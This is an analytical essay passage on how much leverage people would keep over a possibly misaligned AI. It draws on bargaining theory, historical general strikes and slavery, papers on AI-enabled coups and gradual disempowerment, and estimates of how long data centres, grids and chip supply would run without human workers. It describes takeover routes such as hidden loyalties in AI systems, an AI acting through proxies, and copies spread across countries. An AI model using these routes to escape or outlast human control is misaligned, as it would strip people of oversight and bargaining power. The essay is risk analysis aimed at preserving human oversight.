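Suppose that the technician's town uses the AI to run its water supply, and that a stoppage would cost her $60 a day. Without a deal, she could still earn $20 elsewhere but would be $40 worse off overall, so her pay falls from $60 to $30. Her reliance on the AI has the same effect as a threat that the AI could carry out at no loss to itself, and the AI does not have to make the threat. The outside option principle does not protect her from this effect, because she would suffer the loss during the dispute.

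She could regain some of her bargaining power by preparing to manage without the AI. If the town learned to run the pumps by hand and reduced her loss to $20 a day, her pay would rise to $50. Preparing takes practice as well as written procedures, because operating skills fade without use. A chemical plant may have working override buttons and a manual that puts people in charge, yet have no staff who could run it safely for three days without AI. Managers can find out whether their staff could do this only by having them try it, preferably before the plant has to run that way.

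*The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that mutual dependence would give people and superintelligent AI a reason to cooperate, since "neither party can safely defect". In its account, the AI would need the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, partly because nobody can extract engineers' unwritten knowledge by force. People would need the AI's help to keep the economy running as automation caused mass unemployment.

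If the AI did need people for that long, both sides would have a reason to avoid a complete breakdown, but people might still get bad terms. Suppose that a breakdown would cost people $200 and the AI $100, while cooperation would produce $100 for them to share. Nash's split gives the AI the whole $100 and people nothing, because people would lose more in a breakdown.

The post also treats humanity as one party, although the AI would need the engineers far more than the office workers it had made unemployed. According to the post, six large technology companies probably couldn't cooperate to keep the chip industry alive. Getting billions of people to bargain as one would be much harder.

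### Whether trade always beats taking

Some people expect even a very powerful AI to trade with humans, because there is always something to gain from trade. A common reply is that people do not trade with ants, because ants have nothing that people want, and if they did, people would simply take it.

Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3 in sugar, and by one rough guess they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People could not get this work by force, since killing the ants would leave the floor dirty.

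Even a simple agreement, in which ants left a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would be better for both sides than poison. The main obstacle is that people cannot tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return, and ants may not be able to remember a bargain for five minutes. An AI can talk to people, so the comparison fails here.

This shows that the strong can gain by trading with the weak, but not that they always do. Better communication has not given working animals much bargaining power. People train dogs with treats, but they have also bred them to be obedient. Beekeepers calm their bees with smoke, take the honey, leave cheap syrup in its place and kill troublesome queens. A stronger party that can change the weaker one may not need to trade with it, and an AI might find ways to change people.

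Trade also requires the weaker party to keep its promises and to do the work more cheaply than any machine. People can keep promises, though not all of them would. If even 1% responded to an AI's offer with sabotage, the AI might decide that dealing with people wasn't worth the trouble. In the long run, the cost of human work is probably the bigger problem, since people need food, land and energy that an AI could use for something else.

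Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect trade even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can do ten repairs or 100 tests, while a person can do one repair or one test. In the time each takes to do a repair, the robot could do ten tests but the person could do only one. An AI would therefore do better to use the robot for tests and pay the person, say, the value of five tests for each repair.

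But the argument compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a powerful AI might also be able to take people's resources. Suppose the resources that support a person for an hour could run the robot for half an hour. By taking them, the AI would get five repairs instead of one. People would resist, which would make taking less worthwhile, and trade might still be the better option while people had skills that were hard to seize or copy. Even then, the terms could be terrible for people. For example, ants that understood "leave or we will poison you" would probably leave, and both sides would be better off than if the ants had stayed and died.

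While an AI still needed people, they could bargain for a share of what came later. But the share would be due after the AI had stopped needing their work, and it would then have no reason to hand it over unless it valued keeping its word or people could still force it to. People would also have to tell an honest promise from a false one before they did the work. Although they could demand wages in advance, an AI's good behaviour over the next hundred years could only come after the work was done.

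## Historical cases of rulers who needed their subjects' cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people to grow their food, collect their taxes and fight their wars. On a few occasions those people have stopped work and brought a government down within days. Much more often they have kept working for generations under rulers they hated. Many of them had no other job to take, unlike the technician in the bargaining examples, who could turn down the AI's offer and work elsewhere.

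### The theory that power rests on obedience

Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a young man, around 1550. He could not understand why a whole nation would put up with a single tyrant who had only the power they gave him. He argued that the people did not have to fight the tyrant. If they stopped serving him, he would fall like a giant statue that has lost its base.

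La Boétie also tried to explain why this so rarely happens. People born under a tyrant take their condition for granted, and games and feasts keep them quiet. He put most weight on self-interest. Five or six people advise the tyrant and share his profits, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until a great many people gain something from the tyranny. So a tyrant can survive even if most of his subjects hate him, as long as the people who carry out his orders keep doing so.

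The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory and a practical method in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power comes from sources such as authority, skilled helpers, money and the ability to punish, all of which depend on obedience. Even punishment requires police officers and jailers who follow orders. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, many of which involve withdrawing cooperation.

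Brian Martin, a social scientist who shared many of Sharp's aims, objected in 1989 that the theory divides people too neatly into rulers and subjects. It treats obedience as a choice and understates the arrangements that make disobedience difficult. For example, a worker with rent due on Friday isn't as free to walk out as the theory implies.

The thesis is hard to deny as a claim about everyone at once, because a ruler whom nobody obeyed would not be ruling. The weak claim about AI is hard to deny in the same way. But neither claim shows whether one group, such as railway workers, could bring the ruler down alone, or what would happen to them if they tried and nobody joined in.

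### What the campaign data show

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against states between 1900 and 2006, to test political scientists' common assumption that opposition movements turn to violence because it works better. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They defined a campaign as a lasting series of organised, observable events aimed at a target to achieve a goal, and judged success by comparing the campaigners' stated objectives with what the government then did.

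Much of their explanation concerns the people who carry out the ruler's orders. Soldiers and civil servants are more willing to stop obeying when the other side is not trying to kill them. Violence against unarmed people can also backfire by turning the regime's own supporters against it and bringing more people into the streets. This is more likely if the protesters don't hit back and people at home and abroad find out what happened.

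The 53% success rate is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's slide presentation of the research, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), counts 323 campaigns and acknowledges that the project does not explain why campaigns emerge. It also lists the objection that nonviolent resistance arises only where it is likely to succeed anyway. The data leave out people who never managed to organise, so every campaign included had already partly met the fourth condition, that enough people can refuse together. The success rate therefore does not measure how often people whom a ruler needs manage to organise.

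The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley raised a different problem in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018). Many campaigns that count as nonviolent also involved riots and other unarmed violence, so their success may not be due entirely to peaceful methods. The campaigns also combined strikes and boycotts with marches and vigils, which matters even more for the question of leverage because a march may embarrass or frighten a ruler but usually withholds nothing he needs.

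Success has also become less common. In an Epicenter interview, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth gave preliminary figures running to 2017. Nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 50% of the time over the century, but only 33% in the latest eight years. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the success rate of violent campaigns since 2010 at 8%.

Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success rate partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and campaigns came to rely more on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than strikes. Greater brutality is a less convincing explanation. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with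 some lethal violence, compared with 80% in the original period, but mass killings of their members have become rarer. The decline fits the idea that withholding work matters more than protesting, though lower participation could explain it equally well.

### Berlin in 1920 and Ghana in the late 1970s

On 13 March 1920, several thousand right-wing soldiers marched into Berlin after the elected German government ordered their brigade to disband. The army's leaders refused to send troops to stop them. The government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant turned politician, declared himself chancellor.

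The trade unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trains and newspapers and much of its gas, water and electricity. Kapp's soldiers held the ministries, but many of the officials inside refused his orders, and the central bank would not give him money without a valid signature. After four days he gave up and fled to Sweden.

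The effect of the strike is hard to separate from that of the officials, and Kapp was badly prepared. Still, all five conditions for leverage held. He needed the workers and could not replace a capital's railwaymen and engineers in a week. They knew whom they would be serving, because he had announced it. They already belonged to large unions, and the biggest party in the elected government was on their side. Most families could also endure four days without wages or running water.

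The unions found it easier to stop Kapp than to direct the government that returned. They kept the strike going after he left and demanded, among other things, a say in choosing the new cabinet. They got the defence minister's resignation and a list of promises, few of which the government kept. Within weeks the government sent troops, including some units that had supported Kapp, against armed workers in the Ruhr.

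Ghana's military ruler, General Ignatius Acheampong, held out for much longer. He had seized power in 1972, and by 1977 prices were doubling in a year. He proposed a "union government" in which soldiers, police and civilians would rule together without political parties, which many people saw as a way for him to stay in power. Students protested, and in mid-1977 doctors, lawyers and other professionals stopped working to demand that the army give up power. Acheampong promised to restore civilian rule in 1979.

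He then held a referendum on union government in March 1978 and claimed to have won, but few of his opponents believed the result. In July his fellow officers forced him out. Strikes continued under his successor, General Fred Akuffo, who lifted the ban on political parties at the start of 1979. That June, junior soldiers led by Jerry Rawlings seized power and had both generals shot. The planned elections still went ahead, and a civilian president took office in September. Rawlings overthrew him a little over two years later.

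Ghana could not train new doctors in a month, and its doctors could act together through their existing professional association. But it was other officers who removed Acheampong. The professionals' refusal, along with the state of the economy, seems to have persuaded them that keeping him was bad for the army. This kind of leverage works only against a ruler whose colleagues can remove him.

### Slavery and forced labour

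In the late 1780s, the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was the world's largest producer of sugar. Nearly half a million enslaved people did the work, and they outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one. The planters depended almost entirely on their labor, but this gave the enslaved people almost no say in how they lived.

Planters depended on the labor of enslaved people, but not on any particular worker. Slave ships brought in tens of thousands of people a year, so a planter could work someone to death and buy a replacement. Enslaved people knew whom they served, but this did not help them because they still had to find a way to refuse as a group.

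Slave owners in the American South worked hard to prevent this. State laws restricted enslaved people's movements and meetings, patrols watched the roads, and an owner could sell a suspected organiser hundreds of miles from his family. In 1800 an enslaved blacksmith called Gabriel planned a rising around Richmond, Virginia, but two enslaved men warned their owner. Virginia bought the two men's freedom as a reward and hanged Gabriel and more than twenty others. The state had to win over only a few people, like the AI that pays two technicians a cent each to break up a joint refusal.

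Most enslaved people also could not bear the consequences of refusing to work. Owners could whip, sell or kill anyone who stopped, and they controlled the food supply, so a strike could not last long. The violence took far fewer people than the work did. An owner needed an overseer, some neighbours on patrol and a militia for emergencies, and these people were generally willing to help. Slavery therefore depended on the obedience of the free people who enforced it, and enslaved people had very little chance to withhold their labour.

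Enslaved people did have leverage in smaller matters. They could work slowly, break tools or disappear into the woods for a few days. In the rice districts of South Carolina, by custom, they could stop work once they had finished a set task, which gave them some time of their own. Owners who tried to increase the task risked trouble.

Large-scale refusal became possible when the enforcers were divided or someone else offered protection. The revolt that ended slavery in Saint-Domingue began in 1791, when the French Revolution had divided the colony's free population. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people left the plantations for the Union army's lines, which gave them somewhere to go that most had never had before. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois called their departure a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935).

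German workers got rid of Kapp in less than a week in 1920. In 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war, most of them there by force, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce. The war economy needed them badly, but they came from many different countries, had no unions, and could be sent to a concentration camp for refusing to work.

In July 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, thousands of prisoners at the Vorkuta coal mines in the Soviet Arctic went on strike. Officials offered shorter hours and more letters home, and some prisoners went back to work. At one mine where the prisoners held out, troops opened fire and killed dozens. The strike may have helped convince Soviet leaders that the camps were more trouble than they were worth, but the strikers had no way to protect themselves in the meantime.

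### Coups that need no supporters

A slave owner needs few enforcers, but he does need some. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number almost to zero. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and every leader needed soldiers who would follow orders and officials who would go along with the result, any of whom might have refused. The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems obeyed one person, that person could do without the help of nearly everyone else.

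This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, the head of an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty to himself, and they pass it on to the systems they help build, some of which eventually run an army.

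A general strike would then fail the second condition, because the new ruler could have AI do the work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once factories make enough of them. The ruler could also replace the people who had supported the coup, including his closest allies.

Human reluctance is an imperfect check on power. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Although the refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, they caused a public outcry, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. If a machine had carried out the order at once, there would have been no refusals to alert the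 public.

Davidson and colleagues are mainly worried about human rulers, but their argument also applies to a misaligned AI. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems depends instead on those systems and whoever can alter them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if the systems have hidden goals, they may later take power from the coup's leader. By then he would have dismissed most of the people who could have refused to serve the AI.

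One objection is that armies and parliaments would examine such systems carefully before relying on them. Davidson and colleagues expect a good deal of scrutiny and agree that full automation will take time, but they fear that a war or other emergency would cut the scrutiny short.

Their remedies would preserve the possibility of refusal in other ways. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties. Several companies would supply an army's AI, and no one person could command enough of it to seize power. Large operations would need approval from several officers. Autonomous weapons would have an off switch that worked regardless of what the AI had learned. More speculatively, they would be barred from firing at the country's own citizens. AI companies would let their employees keep some influence even after AI could do their jobs.

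A determined leader might abolish these safeguards on his way to power. Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not change a supplier's contract terms by himself, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. Even powerful people have a reason to support the rules now, since they don't know who will be in a position to break them.

These are good remedies when the danger is an ambitious politician, but they are not equally strong against a misaligned AI. Training an AI to refuse illegal orders helps only if the training has worked. Requiring officers' approval, or having an off switch that does not rely on the AI's cooperation, could still help if the training has failed.

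### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose their influence without a coup or any plan by AI systems to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets now serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also in large part because institutions need human work and thought to function. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and so cannot treat them or their families too badly.

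If AI did most of this work, the pressure would weaken in several ways. Companies that people refuse to work for could use AI instead, and unions would lose leverage over other companies. People would also lose much of the money they use to influence what companies produce, since wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century. Governments would draw their taxes from AI profits. Police forces run by AI would have no officers who might refuse an order, and they might be able to predict and prevent protests.

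People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because a company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors, and companies that gained from AI would spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion.

Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money. That would keep people fed, but it would leave them relying on politicians who no longer needed them. A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens live on payments from the government instead, they are the ones with something to lose in a dispute.

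Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. But their power comes from votes and laws, in countries where most other people still work, pay taxes and could strike. They show that a minority can remain influential without being needed, though it is much less clear whether a whole population could.

Slavery fits the argument less well. The planters of Saint-Domingue needed human labour as much as any government has, and they treated the people they enslaved atrociously. Being needed seems to improve workers' treatment mainly when they can withhold their work, leave or fight. Kulveit and colleagues may well be right that people would lose something important if institutions stopped needing them, but being needed was never enough by itself to protect them.

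Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because people would gain more by getting round the rules as AI became more valuable, and countries that accepted the limits might lose out to those that didn't. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

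### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they live largely on outside income, such as money from oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and ordinary citizens have less leverage over them. Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. both compare this with a future in which governments live on the proceeds of AI. In a 2025 essay, Luke Drago called the problem "the intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that are rich in minerals but badly governed. He worries that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else once AI can do the work.

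The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other differences between them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that greater reliance on oil generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

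Every oil state has needed workers. In Qatar, migrants make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, and the country could not function without them. They have little power because the government can deport them and employers can recruit others abroad. In 2022 Qatar deported some of the workers who had protested about unpaid wages. Oil money has allowed Qatar's rulers to choose workers who cannot easily refuse, and an AI with enough money might be able to do the same.

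### How far the cases apply to AI

A human ruler has to make himself known, because people cannot obey a ruler they have never heard of. Kapp announced his government on its first day, and the strike against it began almost at once. A misaligned AI could give its orders through a company or a trusted official, and people might keep working for it because they didn't know it was involved.

Rulers also live among the people they rule. A soldier facing a crowd may see his cousin in it, which gives him a reason to disobey. Stephan and Chenoweth note that nonviolent resistance may have less leverage when the two sides differ in language, religion or culture. The differences between people and an AI could be greater still. An army of robots running copies of the same model would also lack the variety that makes some soldiers waver before others, so the robots might all obey or all refuse. But if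 the AI still relied on human guards and technicians, protesters could appeal to them as they would to soldiers.

Geography would probably help an AI too. The strikers in Berlin shut down the city that Kapp was trying to govern from, but an AI with copies running in several countries could survive a strike in one of them. Workers who had never met would have to strike in all of those countries at once. Acheampong's colleagues removed him, but an AI might have no colleagues who could do that.

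In other ways an AI is more vulnerable than a tyrant. Kapp's soldiers could occupy a ministry without electricity, but a data centre that loses grid power stops when its backup fuel runs out. An AI's operators may also be able to change its goals while they still control it, which no tyrant's servants could do to him.

Timing may matter more than any of these differences. Kapp fell in his first week, before he had found officials who would obey him or money to pay his troops. The slave owners had generations to write their laws and organise their patrols. People would likewise have their best chance of refusing an AI early, before it had found replacements for them, but that is also when the fewest would know what they were dealing with.

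## Workforce and infrastructure data on what AI needs people for

The 1920 strike hurt Berlin almost at once because the strikers' work could not wait. Some of the work behind AI is just as urgent, and some is much less so.

The times in the table are for a case in which everyone in one layer stops work while everyone else continues. They are rough estimates, not published figures, based on the failure rates, stocks and past stoppages described below.

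| Layer | What people do | How long AI could carry on without them (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Swap parts, trace obscure faults | Weeks before large training runs suffer; one to three years before half the servers fail |
| Cooling and electrical plant | Repair pumps, chillers and switchgear | Weeks to months |
| Power grid and fuel | Handle emergencies, repair lines, supply fuel | Hours to days in bad conditions, perhaps weeks in good ones |
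| Networks | Repair cables and switches | Months to years |
| Chip factories | Maintain machines, correct the process | Years on existing chips; production stops within days |
| Chip-making machines | Build, install and service them | Years on existing chips; production falls within weeks or months |
| Raw materials | Mine, refine and purify | Years on existing chips; production falls after some months |
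| Construction | Build data centres and power stations | Existing sites carry on; growth stops within months |

### Servers

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working in lockstep, usually eight to a server, so one fault can halt the whole job. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the best-known figures, which Meta published in 2024 for its Llama 3 model, as a comparison. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 a day for every 1,000 servers.

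Newer clusters fail at similar rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. Lablup, whose software manages AI computers, counted 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers, or about 4.9 a day per 1,000, though its count included machines that had only slowed down.

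Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to ten minutes, so the chips would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raise this to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups, so one group can restart while the others keep running.

Software does most of the restarting, finding the faulty server and replacing it with a spare. When the Meta team deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, its tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. People still had to investigate the worst faults, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. The team traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

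Repairing broken hardware still requires people. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google divides the work. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline and tests it for hours. An AI model then identifies which of the machine's 100 or more replaceable parts is faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician carries out the repair, and the tests run again. If the machine keeps failing, expert technicians take over.

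The system cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on machines with Google's own AI chips. It learned partly from faults experts had labelled and from records of what technicians had tried, so it has absorbed some of their skill. But each new type of machine breaks in new ways, and experts need many months to label enough of its faults to train the system.

Many repairs are simple. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) found that reseating a network card (taking it out and plugging it back in) fixed the problem 63% of the time for a cloud company's own card and 39% for a bought one. Some failures need no repair. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. Because these figures differ so much, any estimate of how often a typical cluster needs a technician is quite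 uncertain.

Still, the failure rates give a rough idea of how long a cluster would last if nobody repaired it. At Meta's rate, 4,000 servers would have about seven hardware interruptions a day. If each interruption permanently disabled a server, and the operator kept one spare for every 20 servers in use, as in Lablup's cluster, the 200 spares would last about four weeks. The job would then have to continue on fewer machines.

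IBM saw 2–5% of its AI hardware fail each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the repairs needed the manufacturer. Without repairs, half the machines would be gone in 14 to 34 months if the failure rate stayed constant, which it probably wouldn't. The rate might fall as the least reliable machines dropped out, since a few machines cause much of the trouble (three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half the occasions on which operators took one out of use). It could also rise as the remaining machines aged.

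Engineers can greatly reduce hardware failure rates. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. Without repairs, half the cluster would fail within about five weeks at 2%, compared with nearly two years at 0.1%.

Running a finished model takes far fewer machines than training a new one. At IBM's failure rates, a tenth of the servers would still work after roughly four to nine years. An AI whose only goal was to keep a few copies of itself running could therefore manage without server technicians for years, as long as it had power and cooling.

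In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed, unstaffed data centre 117 feet to the seabed and left it there for two years. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Microsoft researchers thought the main reasons were the nitrogen inside, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people, who can cause faults by bumping into equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that unrepaired failures would add up over a longer stay. The servers were also ordinary cloud machines, which run much cooler than today's AI servers.

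### Robots in data centres

Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa since June 2025. It has also been testing other robots that restart servers and reseat parts. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on WIRED's reporting, says the cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. One worker thought a successful version could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet do the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of a robotics company told WIRED that the field had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

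Reseating parts may be the task most worth watching for automation by robots, because a single repeated movement fixes so many faults. Even if robots took it over, people would still have to cable new racks.

Other robots do easier work. Some of the largest American data centres use $300,000 robot dogs as guards. Meta has machines that move racks and others that count stock, though the latter can struggle with corners. Google is testing robots too, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports that the company is particularly interested in GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary ones.

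### Cooling and electrical plant

A tightly packed AI server will overheat and shut down within minutes if its cooling stops. Keeping the pumps, chillers, batteries and generators working takes a small staff. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis estimating that an AI data centre usually employs 15 to 300 people. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its huge Hyperion site in Louisiana. These figures are rough, and for a planned site in Queensland the analysis implies about 700 jobs while the developers promise 1,400.

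Operators have trouble filling even these posts. More than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had difficulty finding qualified candidates. The figure was 46% a year earlier, as Dubie reports in Network World, and 28% had lost staff to rival operators. Electrical specialists and junior operations staff were the hardest to find.

Automatic controls already run the plant from minute to minute, and generators start by themselves when the grid fails. Most operators surveyed by Uptime Institute (2025) would let AI analyse sensor readings and predict which equipment needed maintenance, but would not let it control the equipment.

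*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found that 13% of repair tickets at one ByteDance cluster concerned the building or its environment, compared with 41% for hardware and 46% for software. But a failed pump, unlike a failed server, can stop a whole hall, so data centres have spare pumps and chillers. The first breakdown after the staff left might therefore do no harm, but the second or third could. Weeks to months seems a reasonable guess for how long a data centre would keep running without staff.

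### The power grid and its fuel

Electricity supply must match demand from second to second. Computers do most of this matching by adjusting power stations' output every few seconds, and protective switches cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. People decide which stations will run the next day, repair the lines, keep the stations supplied with fuel, and take charge when something unusual happens.

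In February 2021, a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment in Texas as demand soared. Controllers ordered local utilities to cut power to millions of people. The state's grid operator later said the system had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Without the controllers, the grid might have collapsed that night.

In mild weather with no major faults, a grid might run without controllers for days, or conceivably weeks. Once it collapsed, it would stay down, because restarting it takes people. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds on 28 April 2025, and engineers worked until the next morning to restore it.

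How long a power station can run without new fuel depends on its type. Nuclear reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, and coal stations tend to keep weeks of coal on site. Gas-fired stations store very little fuel and depend on pipelines, which also need workers. A data centre's backup generators commonly have enough diesel for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more by tanker.

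A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could keep running after the grid failed, at least at reduced power. Many companies are building generators on site, though mainly because they cannot get a grid connection quickly enough.

### Networks

An AI running in one building needs the outside network only to reach customers, money and other copies of itself. Losing the network would cripple an AI that runs a business but might hardly affect one that does research.

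Undersea cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic, according to Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a map of the supply chain behind AI. Ships' anchors and fishing gear often break them. In *The Cloud Under the Sea* (2024), a feature for The Verge, Josh Dzieza reported about 200 faults a year and only 22 ships assigned to repair them. If each ship carries about 50 people and has a second crew on leave, some 2,000 people keep the world's cables working.

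With around 600 cables in use, 200 faults a year would mean an average of one fault per cable every three years. Traffic can usually take another route, so well-connected countries might stay online for a year or two without repairs. An island with two cables could lose both within months. Switches and routers on land would also fail, but users wouldn't notice the first failures because of spare equipment and automatic rerouting.

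### Chip factories and the knowledge inside them

Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that TSMC in turn depends on other companies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

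TSMC has more than 80,000 staff and ASML more than 40,000, according to their annual reports, though neither figure shows how many people make AI chips. Very few of TSMC's staff carry anything by hand, because vehicles on overhead rails move the silicon wafers between machines and software chooses the route. Engineers and technicians keep the machines within extremely tight limits and work out why a batch has gone wrong. If these workers all left, production would probably stop within days.

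Losing the chip factories would stop AI's growth long before it stopped any existing system, because the chips already in use would be unaffected. Epoch AI found that companies stop using a leading chip to train the most advanced models a median of about 3.9 years after its release. They stop because better chips exist, and the old ones go on doing other work. The computing power added each quarter has also been doubling about every nine months, so roughly half of all AI computing power is less than nine months old.

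The engineers would be harder to replace than one would expect from their numbers, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people use but have never written down and perhaps could not. A cook who can tell by smell when the onions are ready has tacit knowledge.

When Intel's engineers got a new process working in one factory, they often could not say which details had made it work. From the 1990s, because it had no complete written recipe, the company had its other factories copy everything about the first one, down to the lengths of pipes, under a policy called "Copy Exactly!".

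In 2023 TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by about a year, saying that it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan and sent American engineers there for long periods of training. Bloomberg reported that by late 2024 the share of usable chips in the Arizona factory's early production was slightly higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

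Tacit knowledge seems to move mainly with people. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. An AI might learn to do without chip engineers by studying the factories' data, as HardwareDx learns from technicians' records, but those data include only what people chose to measure.

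ASML's machines need regular servicing and spare parts, so its customers depend on its people long after delivery. Without this support, chip production would probably decline over weeks or months as one machine after another drifted out of adjustment.

### Raw materials and construction

Globaia's map shows 32 places in the supply chain where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. They include the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which produce very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon. The map slightly overstates the concentration, since it lists Shin-Etsu as the sole supplier of a light-sensitive coating that other Japanese companies also sell.

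Two of these chokepoints have already been disrupted. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines in September 2024, and the larger producer resumed production about two weeks later. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that had made about half the world's chip-grade neon stopped production. Chipmakers used their stockpiles and found other suppliers. Neither stoppage caused a general chip shortage, so the supply chain may be less fragile than these chokepoints suggest, at least for a few months.

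Miners would find it very hard to withhold materials from AI alone. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites estimates that data centres may account for only about 2% of world demand for copper and silicon by 2030. Governments have more control over supply. China, for example, refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023.

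Construction needs far more people than operation. Hyperion is expected to create 7,500 construction jobs, compared with 1,000 permanent ones. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about five person-years of skilled work, and each megawatt of new generating capacity another six. A one-gigawatt site with its own power stations would therefore take about 11,000 person-years.

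CSIS expects the United States to need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers for AI by 2030. The lower figure is for a boom and bust, and the higher one is for a scenario in which AI transforms the economy as electricity did. An apprenticeship lasts four or five years, and instructors are scarce because they can earn more on building sites. Many older workers will also retire in the meantime, taking skills that they normally pass on by working beside younger people.

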